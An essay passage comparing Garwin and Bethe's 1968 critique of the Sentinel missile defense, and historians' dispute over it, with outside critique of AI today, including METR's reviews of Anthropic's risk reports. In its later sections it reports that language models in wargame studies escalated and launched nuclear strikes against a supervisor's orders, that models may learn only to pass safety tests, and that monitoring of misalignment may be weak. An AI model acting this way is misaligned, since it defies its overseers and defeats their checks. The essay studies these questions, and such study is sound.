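Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973. Von Hippel writes in his obituary of Garwin for Peace Magazine that Garwin's public criticism was probably a significant part of the reason. This is plausible but unproved. Garwin had left the committee the year before, and nearly all of PSAC had opposed Safeguard in private, so Nixon might have wanted to abolish it even without Garwin's public criticism.

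If von Hippel is right, Garwin's dissent helped close a channel that other scientists also used to advise the White House. The comparison with a lawyer leaves out this harm to others, since a lawyer who offends one client usually loses only that client. But by 1969 the channel was of little use on missile defense, if the White House was asking for PSAC's opinion three days after deciding.

### Benjamin Wilson's charge

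The Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson thinks the independent scientist who restrains the government from inside is largely a myth. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he called the leading arms-control advisers "R&D elites" who represented weapons contractors and other military institutions. He argued that they always wanted more research and development, whatever else they recommended, and that they spent a great deal of energy dismissing disarmament as utopian.

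According to a 2025 review in Publishers Weekly, Wilson argues in *Strange Stability* that these scientists criticized policy on technical grounds that helped justify funding for their own research. This could happen with missile defense, because an expert who testifies that a system won't work gives the Pentagon a reason to develop a better one. The O'Neill panel did nearly that.

In January 2026 Wilson criticized Bethe and Garwin by name in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to the magazine's summary, reposted in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 5.1.26* (2026), they became public opponents of the Pentagon's ABM systems while still working privately on behalf of the administration's policy. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a blog post, recounts the book's claim that Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft to *Scientific American* that supported the system,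 and that the editors turned it into an attack through "assertive hand-holding." Matias adds that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

The nuclear historian Barton Bernstein (2026) went through Wilson's documents in *Responsibility in scholarship*, a reply published in the *Bulletin* in April. He accused Wilson of misusing some evidence and ignoring more.

| Document | Wilson's use of it, as Bernstein describes it | Bernstein's objection |
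|---|---|---|
| PSAC recommendation on Nike-Zeus, October 1960 | PSAC thought there were "valid arguments" | PSAC wrote that there "may be" valid arguments |
| Bethe's letter of 26 October 1960 | Bethe recommended $335 million for ABM work | The letter is ambiguous, and Bethe may have been endorsing a $63 million cut |
| Report of PSAC's Strategic Military Panel, October 1965 | The panel backed further design and research | Wilson left out a warning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage" |
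| Material on the editing of the 1968 article | The authors "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon publicly and remain insiders | Wilson admits it is hard to say why they accepted the changes, and cites no evidence of a calculation |
| Garwin's letter to every senator, July 1969 | Wilson gives it one brief sentence | Garwin wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard" |

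Bernstein's corrections about the 1960 and 1965 documents matter, especially the omitted warning, which comes early in an 18-page report, but they leave much of Wilson's argument intact. Bernstein suggests that the 1965 panel may have reached an uneasy compromise, giving the system's supporters continued research instead of the deployment they wanted, which is close to what Wilson calls "development without deployment." Both historians seem to accept that the panel supported work on a system it was wary of deploying. Wilson sees this as serving the arms business, while Bernstein sees it more as what divided advisers do under pressure from the Army and the White House.

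Garwin's letter is Bernstein's strongest evidence. In it, Garwin told the whole Senate that he had helped develop the concepts behind Safeguard, so he was not hiding his role. He also called on other scientists and engineers to speak out and to admit that Safeguard would do very little to help Minuteman survive.

The letter doesn't settle the question of money. Bernstein doubts that Garwin consulted for any defense contractor outside IBM after about 1952, and he asks Wilson for firm evidence that he did. He does not deny that Bethe had financial ties to defense contractors, but he objects to the assumption that they shaped Bethe's views. Wilson has shown that Bethe had a conflict of interest, but not that Bethe changed a recommendation to suit a client. Senators and readers might still have wanted to know about the conflict.

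If true, the claim about the draft is the most damaging. It is hard to reconcile with Garwin and Gottfried's account, in which Bethe decided to oppose a deployment publicly before McNamara announced one. But Garwin was defending his own history nearly forty years later, so a draft from early 1968 would be better evidence.

Bernstein points out that *Scientific American* promoted the article as showing how to "nullify" any ABM system yet visualized, while Bethe and Garwin wrote only of reducing a system's effectiveness. He thinks this wording left them room to accept some very light defense, and that this may have been what was bothering the editor in January 1968. Bethe's acceptance of silo defense fits this reading. On the available evidence, the editors most likely strengthened the claims in a hedged draft, but a real reversal is possible.

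Other researchers can't easily check Wilson's sources, because six of his documents came from Bethe's papers, which the government has since closed for national security reasons. Bernstein has asked Wilson and the *Bulletin* to put copies online. He also asks whether Wilson used Garwin's own papers, most of which were open by late 2024, or the magazine's editorial files. Either collection might contain the draft.

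The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' "Hans Bethe" page also lists replies from Garwin's son Tom, from Herbert Lin and from von Hippel, who worked with both men. As of August 2026, it listed no response from Wilson.

Wilson has made the point more gently elsewhere. His dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson 2014), describes arms-control experts who rallied with local residents and testified against defense policy while using their White House connections. In the Harvard Gazette interview, he said that the scientists served forces they claimed to oppose "sometimes without realizing they were doing it." That version doesn't require anyone to have been calculating, and the documents support it better.

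### Politics in the technical case

Supporters of missile defense had a different complaint, which was that its opponents passed off political opinions as technical findings. Foster told the senators that anyone who asks a scientist for an opinion must find a way to rule out political factors, because scientists have no special competence in politics. He had a point, at least about Garwin and Bethe's claim that an arms build-up makes war more likely.

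But the scientists on Foster's side were no different. Edward Teller, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, told Gore's subcommittee that they favored Safeguard as a step toward a heavy system to protect the population from a Soviet attack. Nixon had explicitly rejected that mission when he announced Safeguard.

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, made the complaint more precisely by disputing a specific estimate. George Rathjens, an arms-control specialist at MIT, had calculated that about a quarter of an undefended Minuteman force would survive a Soviet first strike. Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 percent. The estimates depended on assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand, how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, and whether the Soviets could replace missiles that failed in flight.

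Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for people who analyze such problems mathematically, to examine the experts' conduct. Its committee's findings, published in September 1971, largely supported him and criticized the opponents' calculations as misleading and in places wrong. Rathjens and two of his MIT colleagues, Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, had refused to take part. They and others objected that the society had judged a narrow question in a wider debate and had not held the administration's claims to the same standard.

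Both sides were partly right. Anyone who asks the public to trust a technical judgment should get the numbers right, and a professional society is a reasonable place to take a dispute about them. But the inquiry did little to strengthen the case for Safeguard. If Minuteman was as vulnerable as Wohlstetter thought, the country had more reason to defend it, yet the Army's own analysis had shown that Safeguard was a poor way to do so. The disputed calculation also had no bearing on Garwin and Bethe's article, which was about Sentinel and the defense of cities.

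### What physicists could not assess

Even independent advisers may lack the expertise to judge a system's risks. In *Arguments That Count* (2013), Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technology, compares how physicists and computer scientists judged missile defense. Scientists had recognized since the 1950s that the defense would need very fast computers. But the government's leading advisers were mostly physicists, and they had no way to analyze the risk that complicated software would fail. They instead assessed radar and missile performance, which they could analyze using physics.

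The software risk was serious because nobody could test the full program against a real attack. Some computer scientists warned about this in 1969. But in Slayton's account, their field did not yet have the established methods that let physicists speak with authority, and it took decades to develop them.

Physicists on both sides overlooked the risk of unreliable software, so a more even-handed panel of physicists would probably have missed it too. Garwin and Bethe were lucky that the omission did not make their conclusion wrong, since unreliable software would have been another reason not to build the system. If they had overlooked a risk in the alternative they preferred, they could have been just as confident and given bad advice.

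Software had become a central issue by the time of Reagan's missile-defense program. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon panel on the program's computing and published his reasons for thinking nobody could ever trust its software to work.

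## How far the model fits AI researchers

Garwin and Bethe showed the public why one particular missile defense system would fail. Their work is a narrower model than the treaties and scientific diplomacy that people usually have in mind when they look to nuclear arms control for lessons about AI.

### Who draws the comparison

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that neither its diplomacy nor its inspection methods are ready for AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and they want AI researchers to take a leading role in closing that gap. They list the ABM Treaty among arms control's achievements and praise the Pugwash Conferences, but they don't mention Garwin or Bethe. The work they propose also differs from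 Garwin and Bethe's public criticism, which could start without a treaty. They want researchers to build the tools a treaty would need, such as tamper-resistant monitors that record how much computing power a country's military uses to develop AI.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made the related argument in 2019 that an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy, can bring about arms control for military AI. Fujimoto and Benz take the same idea partly from the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who in a 1992 article traced the ABM Treaty to such a community in the United States. The record of Nixon's and Brezhnev's decisions supports a smaller role for the experts than Adler gave them.

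Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western AI scientists, much as Pugwash brought together Soviet and American ones. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avert nuclear disaster. They proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. As with Pugwash, it is difficult to trace any influence from the scientists to their leaders.

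None of this tests whether the 1968 article itself is a good model. The recent quarrel over Garwin and Bethe doesn't either, since Bernstein doesn't mention AI in his reply to Wilson.

### What the skeptics have right

Fujimoto and Benz concede much to people who reject the nuclear comparison. They credit three of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI to an article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies are developing AI and may give less weight to the national interest. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date by the time negotiators finish it.

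Verification is another problem. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biology, where countries signed a convention banning biological weapons in 1972 but have never agreed on how to check compliance. Private companies do much of the biological research, many countries can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. Military AI is likely to be even harder to check, because inspectors would be looking for software. Fujimoto and Benz admit that the time for AI arms control "may not be now," and suggest that governments start by making their military AI work more open to each other.

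Most of these objections are stronger against a treaty than against a critique. An outsider can publish the weaknesses of an AI system whether or not any country would let inspectors in. But the speed of change makes critics' work harder too. Garwin and Bethe could rely on Sentinel's design staying the same for years, while a company may replace an AI model before its critics have finished studying it.

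### Five advantages that Garwin and Bethe had

Garwin and Bethe criticized a specific program that was awaiting funding, and it had a flaw that outsiders could check by calculation. They knew the subject from the inside but earned their living elsewhere. Some legislators wanted to hear the case, and the two could predict roughly how a rival would respond. In late 2026, AI researchers had some of these advantages, but seldom all of them at once.

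Congress had to approve funds for the Sentinel and Safeguard missile defense systems every year. It doesn't vote on funds for the most capable AI models, because private companies pay for them and decide when to train the next one. Military AI is closer to the 1968 case. The Pentagon is building Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to interpret the incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the version that includes allies and to measure its progress. A researcher who wanted to follow Garwin and Bethe's example would probably find the best target in this program.

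**A flaw that outsiders can check.** Outsiders could check Garwin and Bethe's figures for the cloud of wires by hand. By contrast, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on behavioral tests may have learned only how to pass them.

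The best AI equivalent of the wires may be an experiment that other people can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz describe one from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues put five off-the-shelf language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, and found that models would launch nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders. A defense official could reply that the military will use a different model, trained for the purpose. The Army could not make a similar reply about the wires, because an attacker could cut them to match any wavelength the Army's radars used.

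**Inside knowledge and a separate livelihood.** The people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that build them and, as Cotra points out, stand to gain from going faster. Scientists elsewhere have less to gain, but they also have much less evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tries to combine inside evidence with independence from the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to that of its own employees.

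In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of these employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Garwin and Bethe were also too close to the government to meet that standard, but their closeness was part of what made them useful.

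Gyges's other, more serious objection is that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. Garwin still knew how radar worked after Nixon abolished PSAC, but an evaluator who lost access to Anthropic would soon have expertise only in obsolete models.

**A legislature willing to listen.** American lawmakers hear from AI experts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, submitted testimony to the Senate in 2023. But the senators who heard Bethe in 1969 were about to vote on whether to pay for the Safeguard missile defense system. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about METR. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Garwin and Bethe couldn't punish anyone either, so they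 depended on Congress to act on what they said. AI critics also need someone with the power to act on what they say.

Amodei has proposed principles for such a law, including outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These measures would supply much of what is missing. However, a company that helps write the law may weaken it. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record.

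Garwin and Bethe could predict how a rival would respond to a missile defense partly from how the United States had responded to Moscow's. For AI, the rival is usually China, and people who take AI's danger seriously disagree about what China would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that declining to build AI could simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers."

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei thinks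 a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Their disagreement depends largely on Chinese politics, about which AI researchers have no special knowledge.

### Warnings that make a technology more attractive

Even a critic with all five advantages might make the wrong kind of argument. Garwin and Bethe said that Sentinel would not do its job, so anyone who believed them had less reason to build it, regardless of their views on China or the Soviet Union. Many warnings about AI have the opposite effect. If researchers say that a machine may soon be able to overpower governments, a general may conclude that his own country should build it first.

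Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb, then helped build it once it looked workable and the Soviets might get it too. Leaders of AI companies now reason similarly, according to So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. They admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but say they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors.

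A warning that nobody could control such a machine is more like the 1968 article. A weapon that its owner can't control isn't much use, so a government that fully believed the warning would have little reason to race. But a government can see an AI system's power long before it sees anyone lose control of one, so it may accept that the machine will be powerful and hope that its own engineers can control it.

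The closest match to Garwin and Bethe's article is a critique showing that a particular safeguard will fail. Sentinel's flaws were a reason not to buy it, but if a company's system for monitoring its AI models doesn't work, the obvious response is to improve the monitoring. The failure becomes a reason to stop only if the company has promised not to go ahead without a working safeguard, or the law forbids it to.

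Anthropic once made promises of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. Calvin complained that the third version abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. There may be good reasons for it, especially if competitors would carry on anyway, but Anthropic can now more easily accept a critic's findings and continue.

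Critics of military AI don't have this problem to the same degree. If the Pentagon wants a system to give commanders reliable advice in a crisis, evidence that it escalates unpredictably is a direct reason not to buy it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

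Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they called its evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and training.

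METR's critique of safeguards comes from people with inside knowledge, like Drell and Goldberger when they contradicted the Pentagon about the O'Neill report. But it gave lawmakers much less to act on than Garwin and Bethe's article did. A senator who accepted Garwin and Bethe's argument could vote against Sentinel. Someone who accepts METR's learns that Anthropic's models were probably safe in July, for a reason that will stop applying as the models improve. That is arguably more alarming than Anthropic's own account, but it doesn't identify a decision the company should have made differently.

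This kind of reassurance can weaken quickly. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The October reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight." They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, although it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing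 confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, which is more than PSAC's members could do in 1969. Garwin and Bethe's readers had to trust them on some points but could check the physics behind most of the argument, whereas METR's readers have to trust its judgment on the central question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

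### Critiques of proposed limits

Some of the critiques that most resemble Garwin and Bethe's are about proposals for slowing AI down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of writing. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

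Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could also game it, and a limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Garwin and Bethe had similarly argued that an attacker could go around a terminal defense.

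Kaplan co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer, so he has a stake in which limits the industry adopts. This stake matters less than a similar one would for METR's review, because readers can follow the argument without trusting him. He also published Anthropic's pretraining results and offered to work with other companies on shared measures.

The obvious alternative to perplexity is computing power, which Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting for military AI. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily, but it has a similar weakness. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was the better measure, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

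On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, then estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which may explain part of the difference. Like McNamara's forecasts of American deaths, the estimate depends on assumptions about how people will behave, and it could easily be off by a large factor.

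### Whether any decision changed

There is little evidence so far that these critiques have changed what a company builds. Kaplan's and Lifland's appeared in the first days of December 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect. METR's earlier reviews had some effect on what Anthropic wrote. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and Anthropic then supplied a revised version. In May METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and again expected the company to revise the public text. Correcting a safety report is worthwhile but is a much smaller step than holding back a model.

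Accidents seem to have done more. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Fear of a nuclear accident likewise helped the physicists draw attention to their objections to Sentinel. But Congress could refuse to pay for Sentinel, while OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how much to slow down and for how long.
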